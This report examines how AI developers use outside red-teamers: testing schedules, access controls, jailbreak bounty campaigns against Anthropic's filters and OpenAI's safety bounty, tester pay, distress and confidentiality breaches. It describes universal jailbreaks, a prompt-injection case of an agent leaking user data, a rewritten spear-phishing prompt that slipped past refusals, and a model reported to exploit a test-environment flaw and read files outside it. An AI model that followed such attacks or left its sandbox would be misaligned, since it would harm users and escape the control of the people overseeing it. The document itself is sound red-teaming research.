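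The contrast between months and days is partly misleading, because GPT-4's testers each spent only 10 to 40 hours on the work, which a person with no other commitments could do in a week. But most outside experts have other jobs, and a chemist with teaching duties may not have 40 free hours in the week a developer chooses. Short testing windows therefore favour full-time testers and firms over the academics OpenAI originally recruited. They also leave less time to fix faults and check the repairs. Automation helps with known attacks, since a computer can rerun thousands overnight, but it is less helpful for the unexpected discoveries that developers hire outsiders to make.

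Later evidence is patchy. The clearest dates are for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The 18 days from first access to final report left OpenAI time to correct the missing refusals, but SecureBio had only a week with the launch candidates. It is also an organisation with its own benchmarks ready to run, so its schedule doesn't show how long a freelancer would get.

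The versions SecureBio tested all shared one underlying model, which supports OpenAI's claim that an early version can be very close to the final one. But a change to the safeguards raised refusals on one task from 2.1% to 100%, so results from an early version can accurately reflect a model's knowledge and still be out of date on which requests it refuses.

Frequent releases make long campaigns harder to arrange. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a six-month test of one model would have run well past the launch of the next. OpenAI partly makes up for this by using organisations that already know its safeguards and by continuing to test after release. Testing after release is sensible, but it cannot protect people who use the model in the meantime. If a developer can't allow more time before launch, it could at least tell testers the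 dates early enough for them to make time.

### Technical limits on a tester's account

Ahmad and colleagues call for control of information and "stringent access protocols" but do not describe any. OpenAI similarly says that sensitive access, including to helpful-only models, requires strict security measures, which it updates as models improve. OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish every detail, but outsiders cannot tell whether a biologist with a helpful-only model uses it on her own laptop or on a locked machine in OpenAI's office.

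OpenAI can restrict what a tester reaches by choosing the version and the product, and it kept GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and internal safeguard rules out of the model's external interfaces. It has also encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened control over who can reach them. These measures make the model harder to steal, but they would not stop a tester from sharing a password. OpenAI's monitoring of the model's tool use probably would not stop that either, because it is meant to catch the model exceeding its instructions. A stranger who logged in and gave the model instructions might look like an ordinary user.

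Individual accounts, expiry dates, logs and watermarks are also standard controls in security work. OpenAI may well use all of them, but it doesn't mention any when describing outside testers' access in its 2025 account of external testing or in the Sora and GPT-6 Astra cards.

| Control | What it would do | Its limits | Nearest documented practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual account | Links each request to one tester | She can still lend it to somebody | Biology bounty entrants must have their own ChatGPT accounts |
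| Expiry date | Ends access without anyone having to remember | Does not remove what she has copied | Campaigns have end dates, but these may not apply to logins |
| Log of requests | Helps staff trace a leaked prompt or notice a stranger | Cannot record a photograph of the screen | OpenAI has kept no data for some evaluators |
| Watermark naming the tester | Shows whose copy of a document or video leaked | She may be able to crop or retype it | Sora marks videos as AI-made |

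These measures can conflict with a tester's own interests. A log helps the developer investigate a leak, but it also lets staff watch her methods as she develops them. That could matter to an evaluation organization with secret test questions, since a developer that saw them could train a model to pass. An individual is less likely to have a private set of questions, and she might welcome a log if OpenAI wrongly suspected her of a leak.

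Watermarks need some adaptation for text. A developer could word the instructions slightly differently for each tester, and then trace a leaked copy to its source. Marking a model's replies this way is harder because a tester can paraphrase them. OpenAI uses metadata, visible marks and digital fingerprints to establish where a Sora video came from. It presents these as ways to show viewers that a video is artificial, and does not mention using them to identify testers.

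OpenAI has published clearer rules for some customers than for its red-teamers. Individuals who want Daybreak Blue, a service that lets defenders do security work the ordinary model would refuse, must verify their identity and turn on Advanced Account Security. Those who leave that setting off get only standard access. OpenAI could easily require the same of freelance testers, and may already do so.

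Testers of the newest models also need protection from the model. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security firm, tested GPT-6 Astra in isolated environments without access to the public internet. But isolation can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in the test environment and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. If a freelancer let such a model run programs on her home computer, it could expose her files or another client's, even if she broke no rules.

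## What closed and open bounty campaigns found and paid

Anthropic has asked both invited testers and the general public to break the same kind of safeguard, so its bounties are the closest thing to an experiment on whom a developer should admit. The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters that screen users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

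### The invite-only round of 2024

Few developers would pay for jailbreaks when Anthropic announced its bounty in August 2024. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that many earlier bounties had excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly accepted that every model in use could be jailbroken to some extent. Anthropic limited its offer to universal jailbreaks, so a single bad answer that nobody could repeat would not qualify.

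*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied to join Anthropic's bounty campaign. Anthropic asked them about their experience and set open-ended questions, then had an older model, Claude 3 Opus, score their answers from one to five for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, nearly all of them high scorers, including university professors, professional red-teamers and some newcomers. Written answers are a weak test of ethics, since a dishonest applicant can write what she thinks Anthropic wants to read. The scores were not a good guide to commitment either, since only 183 of those invited became active, which meant sending at least 15 requests and triggering the filters at least three times.

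The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, which Anthropic had chosen so that the answers would not be information hazards. Anthropic told them how the system was built. Claude graded the answers using a marking scheme, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as a helpful-only model's typical answer. For most of the round, testers could resubmit each report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered.

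Over two months the testers sent in 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine reports passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, the best report answered five questions, and the best tester answered six across all their reports. One report had seemed to win, but a mistake in the set-up had let testers receive a little more text after the filter should have cut Claude off. Anthropic could fix that mistake without changing the filters, though a real attacker could have exploited it.

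Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this effort is the bottom of a range. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and the hours 69 testers reported in a survey, and they warn that people may have overstated their hours.

The result is less impressive than the hours of testing make it seem, because the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Filters that strict are easier to defend, but few customers would tolerate them. But the partial successes were also less serious than they appear. Many of the best-scoring answers earned points for relevant technical words without giving instructions anyone could follow, so the testers had partly exploited the marking scheme rather than bypassed the filters.

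### The open challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a public version on 3 February 2025, the day it announced the results of the closed round. Anyone could attempt its eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number passed the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who tried and failed it.

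Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's method borderline, partly because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself. The other two, Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana, used methods that Anthropic did not count as universal.

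On 5 February, two days after the start, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Tagliabue won the $10,000 and the team won the $20,000. Anthropic also paid the other two winners $25,000 between them, which it had not promised, bringing the total to $55,000.

| | Invite-only round, 2024 | Open challenge, February 2025 |
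|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 people invited | Anyone |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Filters | Strict prototype | Version aimed at chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One resubmission per report for most of the round | Automatic grading during the challenge |
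| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, rising with the number of answers | Two prizes for coming first, then two extra awards |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Any of several differences between the two campaigns, rather than greater talent, might explain why open entrants succeeded in a week after a chosen group had failed for two months. Before the open challenge, Anthropic had improved its system to refuse far fewer harmless requests. The open entrants had to get the model to answer fewer questions, all about one kind of weapon. They also got much faster feedback. Anthropic points out that entrants could check their results with the grader, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked.

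A fair test would give both groups the same filters, questions, prizes and feedback for the same length of time. With less work, Anthropic could also have checked whether any of the winners had applied in 2024 and been turned away. Even one such winner would have been better evidence against the selection process than the comparison above. Anthropic named the winners but did not publish whether any of them had been rejected in 2024.

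### Later rounds and their results

In May 2025 Anthropic went back to inviting testers, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the filters, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Testers from the 2024 programme took part from the start, and experienced newcomers could apply. The round was due to run until 18 May. On 22 May Anthropic moved its participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and kept applications open. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic did not explicitly promise money for these reports, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

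*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) compared four versions of the filters that bounty participants had attacked. Top prizes ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

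| Filters | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks by bounty members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| New design, which reads each reply together with the request | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

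Cunningham and colleagues do not date the four campaigns, but the models match those in the programmes from May 2025 onwards. The first row is the most relevant to deciding whom to admit. Invited testers found four universal jailbreaks of the older design, in a self-reported average of 27 hours each. A closed group can therefore break this kind of safeguard, and the 2024 group probably failed in good part because the prototype was so strict.

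The new filters in the last row may well be much better, but this campaign was too small to prove it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. However, they made only 198,000 attempts, compared with 695,000 on the older design, where four universal jailbreaks were found. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 on average. If discoveries are independent and occur at a steady rate, testers making that many attempts on the older design would find none about one time in three. The single high-risk vulnerability is slightly stronger evidence of improvement, since the older design's rate implies 3.7, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and raised the rewards for universal attacks, so even these estimates are rough.

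According to a footnote, no bounty member found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic's public bounty on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 also ended without a universal jailbreak, and that result calls for the same caution, because a bounty shows only what its participants could do for the money on offer.

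### What the prizes were worth

The open challenge paid $55,000, or about $162 for each of the 339 participants and about $15 for each hour they worked. The closed round paid better, with $95,000 working out to about $519 per active tester and about $20 an hour, though the hourly figure could be anywhere from $13 to $29 because the hours are uncertain. The $95,000 includes nearly $3,000 that Anthropic paid for survey responses, at $50 each.

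Paying the same people by the hour instead of in prizes would have cost Anthropic far more. At $100 an hour, even 3,000 hours would have cost $300,000, over three times what Anthropic paid in the closed round, and the best estimate of 4,720 hours would have cost $472,000. A developer paying wages would probably have hired fewer people and monitored their hours, so Anthropic probably saved less than the difference.

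The money was also distributed unevenly. The average in the open challenge was $162, but four entrants shared the full $55,000 and the rest got nothing. Pay in the closed round was somewhat less all-or-nothing because Anthropic rewarded partial success, so it spent $95,000 without receiving a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later shifted rewards towards universal attacks, paying less for those that answered fewer questions. This directs effort towards the most dangerous flaws but makes red-teamers' pay less certain.

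Prizes move the risk of finding nothing from the developer to the tester. Because only the first finder wins, she also risks succeeding too late to be paid. She can't judge either risk well because she doesn't know how strong the filters are or how many people are ahead of her. Anthropic knows more about both and can spread the cost over hundreds of entrants, so it is much better placed to bear the risk.

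Failed attempts are also useful to the developer. Anthropic's main claim for its filters is that people spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, and testers earned little or nothing for most of those hours. A tester who reports 30 hours of failed attempts adds to that evidence but gets no prize for it. The $50 surveys were an exception, and Anthropic told testers that the payment did not depend on how many hours they reported. It could extend the idea by paying a small flat fee to anyone who documents a serious attempt.

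Many entrants have reasons besides money to take part. People were attacking the open challenge before Anthropic offered any money, and the winners got public credit. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes Asanova on what the experience taught her about testing. A public win can also help a newcomer find paid work. That benefit may be smaller in the invite-only programme because participants in the $35,000 version must sign an NDA, according to the forum post.

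OpenAI promises third-party assessors that no payment is "ever contingent on the results", while its own biology bounty pays only for success. The two methods fit different jobs. An assessor gives an opinion on how dangerous a model is, and readers would have good reason to distrust that opinion if her fee depended on it. A bounty hunter hands over an attack that the developer can run again, so her motives matter less. Prizes still distort the work, since some testers wrote answers to suit the marking scheme. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that testers earned their money with answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive.

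### Whether invitations keep out the best attackers

Some talented jailbreakers have no track record. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued for public safety bounties without prior vetting, partly because they reach a wider community and can reveal promising people. The forum post argues that Anthropic and OpenAI set overly strict entry requirements for their private programmes. It proposes letting applicants prove themselves on a test system that contains nothing secret, perhaps with an AI model grading their attempts.

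Anthropic's numbers give this argument some support. It turned away about 400 applicants in 2024, while more than half of those it invited barely took part, so it could have admitted many more people without the active group growing much. Its selection was less narrow than critics might assume, though, because it admitted newcomers who wrote good answers. The experts who broke the two-stage version are not clear evidence for open entry. Cunningham and colleagues do not identify them, but they thank the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking various versions. If the experts came from those groups, they were chosen at least as carefully as the bounty members.

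One of the two main reasons Anthropic has given for limiting bounties to invited testers is that they get early access to safeguards it has not deployed. This is persuasive when the model is also unreleased, since a stranger could reveal what it does or when it is coming. It is less persuasive when only the filters are unreleased, because in February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of its filters before putting the method into its products. It avoided much of the danger by using a model it had already released and a fixed set of questions.

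The other reason is feedback. Anthropic said in 2024 that starting small would let it refine its process and give timely, constructive replies, and it gave a similar reason in 2025. Staff can discuss a failed report with a few hundred people but not with everyone who has an account. Automatic grading weakens this point, since Anthropic's grader made few errors in the open challenge. According to Anthropic's own later check, rerunning the grader with improvements would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. But people still had to judge which of the four winning methods were universal, and that takes time. Outsiders may also be waiting for replies already. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who had described several jailbreaks in July complains that the company does not answer such reports. This is only the researcher's account, but it fits the worry that a developer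 with a private group will neglect everyone else.

Misuse is a third reason. Anthropic at first gave testers in the bounty credits to spend on its models, then replaced them with access to one designated model, partly to prevent misuse of its platform. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they excluded anyone who had 5% or less of their requests blocked by the filters, because such people might have joined for purposes other than red teaming. Free use of an expensive model is an obvious attraction. Anthropic had approved these testers, and an open programme with the same access would presumably attract more such people.

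Inviting testers makes sense for unreleased models and for extensive access, but makes little sense for a safeguard that the public will soon encounter anyway. A developer can run a closed round first, fix what it finds, and then open the same questions to everybody for a week. Anthropic did roughly this in 2024 and 2025. The open week cost $55,000 and produced a universal jailbreak that Anthropic could study before relying on the filters in its products.

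### OpenAI's public safety bounty

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026, mainly for faults in products that act on a user's behalf. For example, an AI agent might read hidden instructions on a web page and send the user's private data to a stranger. OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least half the time. The forum post calls this far too strict, since an attack that works once can do serious damage. The objection is reasonable, although OpenAI needs some way to separate a real flaw from a fluke. The bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around its account bans.

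The rewards are small. OpenAI sets each one at its own discretion, up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A few days after the launch, DIGIT found that OpenAI had rewarded two reports, paying $500 on average. Its older bounty for ordinary security flaws had rewarded 417 by then. When the forum post appeared, the safety bounty had reached six rewards and the recent average had fallen to $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but notes that outsiders cannot check because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

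OpenAI pays much more for some security work. In November 2026 it raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). That is more than three times the top prize in its biology bounty and 23 times the maximum in the public safety bounty. A high reward makes sense because such flaws can expose every customer at once and criminals will pay for them. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could also do enormous harm, and it is hard to see why its finder should earn so much less.

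OpenAI's rules, as quoted in the forum post, exclude jailbreaks because they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Google's bounty pays up to $20,000 for AI flaws but does not reward jailbreaks either. Someone who happens to find a way to get weapons advice from ChatGPT would therefore normally have to apply to the biology bounty, be accepted and sign an NDA before they could earn anything for it.

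## What red-teamers say about pay, working conditions and secrecy

Testers who work for an hourly fee take less risk than bounty hunters. OpenAI promised payment in its call for network members but did not give a rate, so the best evidence on fees comes from testers. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Murgia reported that most of the testers she interviewed had earned about $100 an hour. For 10 to 40 hours of work each, that comes to $1,000 to $4,000.

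Many of her interviewees thought OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the company for removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn, who asked about cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed the answers were, but saw them become much safer during testing. But Dan Hendrycks worried about plug-ins that let the model act through other services, and Heather Frase wanted continued testing after launch and a public record of incidents. The article is mainly about the model's dangers and reports no complaints about pay or treatment.

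Aviv Ovadya, another GPT-4 tester, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that red-teaming should go further. Red-teamers help a company fix its system, but a model can also damage public trust or make fraud easier. Ovadya proposed "violet teaming", which would give people outside the company access to the technology so they could build defences for the institutions it threatens, as far as possible before release. A tester who found that GPT-4 wrote convincing scams could then help build a tool to detect them, as well as ask OpenAI to make the model refuse to write them.

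### An unpaid tester's account

Nathan Labenz, whom Murgia also interviewed, was more critical of how OpenAI ran the project. He described his experience in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, written days after the company's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. Labenz had seen GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022 and asked to join the safety review. He says he then tested it for two months, 80 hours a week and almost entirely alone. That is roughly 700 hours, far above Murgia's range, and would come to about $70,000 at $100 an hour.

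He was not paid. He heard that other testers received $100 an hour, possibly up to a limit, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned this to him and he never asked. His case is evidence that OpenAI did not tell every tester about payment, but it does not show that OpenAI refused to pay.

Labenz also complained that OpenAI gave testers little direction, coaching or feedback. He recalled that only half of the 30 or so participants were engaged and that most had little skill at writing prompts. He thought they underestimated GPT-4 because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step.

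Later research partly supports his view that guidance matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Some instructions told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. The researchers then rewrote five sets of instructions meant for people into 45 versions and had an AI model follow them in 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, so Labenz's colleagues might have done better if OpenAI had shown them good prompts. But very broad descriptions of the risk worked better than moderately specific ones, so OpenAI's open-ended approach may not have been a mistake. Human testers could respond differently from the AI attacker.

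These are accounts of early practice. OpenAI had only a couple of hundred employees when Labenz was testing, by his estimate.

### Whom researchers have interviewed

Academic studies cover more people than these first-person accounts, but few of their participants were outside red-teamers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied the well-being of people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI models. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked red-teamers and people in related jobs about their daily work, methods and stress, and what happened after they identified a risk. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited people who face a particular prejudice, had them prompt chatbots to express it, and measured their mood and self-esteem before and after.

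| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Outside red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Survey of 67 people, 9 of them red-teamers; interviews with 22, including 7 red-teamers | Personal contacts, technology companies and their suppliers, then referrals | Number not given; about a fifth of all those surveyed were full-time contractors |
| Ren and colleagues | Interviews with 17 people working in China | LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then referrals | Two outsourced red-teamers and one external expert |
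| Kim and colleagues | 20 people who had attended less prestigious universities in South Korea | Notices on two online forums, which drew 117 volunteers | None; research participants paid $38 a session |

None of these samples is random, and each leaves out people whose experience might be different. Companies helped Zhang and colleagues find participants, and a company has little reason to pass an invitation to its unhappiest contractors. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, with questions based on their published work. People whose work is all under an NDA would have had little published work to discuss. The press has favoured established experts. Of the 14 GPT-4 testers Murgia named, ten worked or studied at a college or university.

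NDAs also affect what people are willing to say. A tester can safely call the work tiring, but she could be sued for describing a finding that her client ignored. She may also stay quiet because she wants to be hired again. Labenz kept quiet about a flaw in GPT-4 for about a year, partly to avoid helping criminals and partly because he feared harming his relationship with OpenAI. Testimony given under these pressures can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

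### Low or uncertain pay

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) claims that AI companies compensate outside experts with prestige, free use of their models and job opportunities "rather than dollars". That was true of Labenz but not of most of Murgia's interviewees. The essay presents no new data on pay, so Murgia's interviews are better evidence, at least for GPT-4.

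Later rates may be lower. The $70 to $84 an hour in Mercor's July 2026 listing is less than the GPT-4 testers got, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ and a staffing firm may keep part of what the client pays. Both rates are well above the $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic's early jailbreak bounties averaged.

For an occasional tester, the number of hours matters more than the rate. OpenAI's stated policy is to pay network members for each project, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair compensation. But a member who works five hours in a year would earn only $500 at $100 an hour. That is acceptable for a salaried professor, but not for someone trying to make a living from red-teaming. Developers that recruit this way will tend to get people who don't depend on the income.

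Contract work also rarely comes with health insurance, which matters in the United States. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that red-teamers form a body like the American actors' union, whose members can qualify for insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. At $100 an hour, a tester would have to work about 275 hours to earn that much, and most GPT-4 testers worked no more than 40. The same threshold would therefore help full-time contractors but exclude most of the academics OpenAI occasionally calls on.

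### No word on what became of a finding

At the end of his project, Labenz told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's launch but that the company did not have the model under control. He asked whether it had set conditions for release and what it would do if it could not control later models. By his account, OpenAI thanked him for the feedback and would not answer.

Labenz learned what had happened to one of his findings by testing the public model himself. He had written a prompt that got GPT-4 to carry out spear phishing, a scam in which the attacker tailors messages to one victim. The prompt worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, which refused the original wording but complied with a subtler one. Labenz believed that OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. OpenAI may have had a reason for leaving it, such as not wanting to block legitimate security training, but he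 had no way of knowing.

Ren and colleagues' interviews show why a company might prefer not to answer. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a delayed launch. One outsourced red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. The other outsourced red-teamer's team, testing a weather prediction system, fabricated disaster reports and paused the sensors. Managers first thought the fake reports might be good for social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. He said the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

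Both men had been hired to attack other companies' systems, so their position was close to a freelancer's. But all 17 participants worked in China, where regulation differs, and many tested ordinary commercial products such as a virtual fitting room. Their accounts describe an incentive that any developer faces when testing comes late, though they are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic suppresses findings.

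Developers sometimes don't tell red-teamers about the improvements their work led to. Zhang and colleagues held workshops with 14 content workers, who strongly agreed that they lacked "closure", meaning hearing what good their work had done. Kahn, by contrast, could see GPT-4's answers improve while she still had access. A tester whose access ends before the fixes begin has to wait for the public release and retry her prompts to see whether the model has improved, which may break her agreement.

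OpenAI responds that it publishes many of its testers' findings in system cards and blog posts. This helps a tester only if her finding is among them, and even then she may not recognise it in a summary. The company could simply tell her whether it has fixed the fault, disputes it or is still looking at it. This would let her correct a misunderstanding before launch and would give an attacker very little, whereas explaining a fix in detail could help somebody get round it.

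### No public credit

An interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that people notice red teaming only when something goes wrong. This is partly the nature of safety work. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, its users can't tell that a chemist once got it to do so. Secrecy makes the problem worse for freelancers, who may be unable to show future clients any of their work, whereas employees can at least list a job title.

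OpenAI has answered this complaint by naming outside testers in the acknowledgements of its system cards, and Anthropic named the winners of its open jailbreak challenge. A winner can point to a specific achievement, but a long list of names does not show who found the worst flaw and who only attended one session. Developers could credit people for individual findings without publishing the prompts, as software companies often do with security flaws.

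Not every tester would want to be named publicly. A biologist known to have obtained weapons advice from a model might attract unwelcome attention, and a tester who criticises a product may not want its maker's customers to know her name. It would be best to ask each tester.

### Disturbing material

To find out whether a model will produce something horrible, a tester has to ask for it and examine the result. Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a law firm partner, described this work in the Boston Globe in January 2024 and discussed it with WBUR (2024) the following month. In a passage quoted by Pendse and colleagues, Selinger and Leong wrote that they would remember one dead face for far too long and that the work takes "a deep emotional toll".

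Some of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed described moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values. One red-teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language. People could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. This seems a particular hazard of red teaming because red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help to make the harmful material they see.

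The survey results were milder. The nine red-teamers dealt with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week. Across all 67 workers, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. In the later workshops, moral injury was among the problems participants were least inclined to endorse. Pendse and colleagues cite this research when they write that red-teamers are suffering traumatic distress. The research supports that claim for some individuals but cannot show how many, and people too distressed to continue may already have left the job.

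In the survey, longer exposure was associated with worse sleep, which suggests that an expert who tests for 20 hours over several months faces less risk than a full-time contractor. But even a short session can cause distress when the material is personal. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent no more than two and a half hours on the session, and they reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group. They also felt a greater sense of agency and saw themselves as protecting others. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed symptoms of trauma, so an unscreened group might have found it harder. Developers that hire people to test for prejudice against their own communities would do well to copy the screening and the warning about offensive content the volunteers received.

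A woman at a Chinese technology company told Ren and colleagues that managers had gradually moved all testing for AI-generated pornography to women after men said the work was affecting their lives. The researchers report that managers considered the women more stable and less likely to leave.

### Support, and talking under an NDA

Developers acknowledge the risk. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources and informed consent for OpenAI's outside testers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work by Microsoft's in-house team, warns that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content and discusses support for them. Neither source shows what support freelancers receive. All 67 workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional support, but most were full-time employees. One interviewee said well-being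 sessions were "not for vendors", meaning outside suppliers' staff. The outsourced tester of the weather system told Ren and colleagues that his company offered some guidance in meetings but left workers to look after their own mental health.

Only five of the nine red-teamers in the survey had used the support available to them. Some of the others may not have needed it, and one interviewee reported not feeling affected enough. Gillespie and colleagues warn against assuming this of everyone, and criticise the organisers of a large public red-teaming event for treating unused on-call therapists as a sign that the event had been safe. Workers may also avoid support because they feel ashamed or fear for their jobs. Content moderators have told researchers that they worried a company counsellor might report them to their employer.

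Talking to co-workers may help red-teamers more than counselling does. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which content moderators who talked to co-workers were less distressed, while use of mental health services had no significant link with lower distress. Freelancers have less chance to do this, because they often work from home and may not know who else is on the project. Pendse and colleagues propose groups where red-teamers from different companies could talk about how the work affects them. They think NDAs may allow this, because the agreements typically cover the flaws testers find and may not cover their feelings.

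Testers could find it hard to talk about their distress without revealing confidential material. OpenAI's NDA for its biology bounty covers every prompt and every reply from the model. Under similar terms for an image generator, a tester could tell others that she was sleeping badly, but describing the picture that kept her awake would reveal a reply. A cautious person might say nothing, even to a therapist. Neither Pendse and colleagues nor Gillespie and colleagues describe a developer using an NDA to stop anyone from getting treatment. But the exceptions in the contract wording that OpenAI has published do not mention therapists, so a tester may not know whether she can speak freely to one. A developer could fix this by adding a sentence that lets testers discuss anything they have seen with a licensed clinician, who already has a professional duty to keep it private.

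## Documented and alleged breaches of confidentiality

Nathan Labenz, the unpaid GPT-4 tester, is the only person in a well-documented breach who was clearly an individual red-teamer. Other public cases involve artists with early access, an employee of a model-evaluation firm, and unidentified people. These cases are useful for comparison because a freelance red-teamer may have the same kinds of secrets and the same kind of login.

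| Case | What got out | Apparent motive | Link to red teaming | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, autumn 2022 | A safety concern and the model's existence | Conscience | Individual red-teamer | Detailed, but only his own account |
| Sora, November 2024 | Access, then outputs | Protest | Artists with early access; the group said it included red-teamers | Strong, because it happened in public and OpenAI responded |
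| Claude Neptune, May 2025 | A codename and test dates | Unknown | None established | One website, though the dates fit a real campaign |
| Claude Neptune v3, probably mid-2025 | Instructions and descriptions of outputs | Perhaps status | Unnamed testers | One website |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access | Curiosity | Worker at a contractor that evaluates models | Strong on the access, weaker on the motive and method |
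| Claude Oceanus, June 2026 | A codename and alleged outputs | Perhaps status | None established | Social media posts |
| Alleged resale of Oceanus, June 2026 | Access | Money | Unidentified seller | Unconfirmed |

### Labenz and the OpenAI board

The first version of GPT-4 that Labenz tested tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI gave him a version that it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request, but that version still answered when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

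Nathan Labenz decided he had a duty to inform somebody more senior when OpenAI would not tell him what it planned to do about later models. He first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. He told them that GPT-4 seemed safe enough, but that the next model might not be unless safety work improved. They advised him to talk to OpenAI's board.

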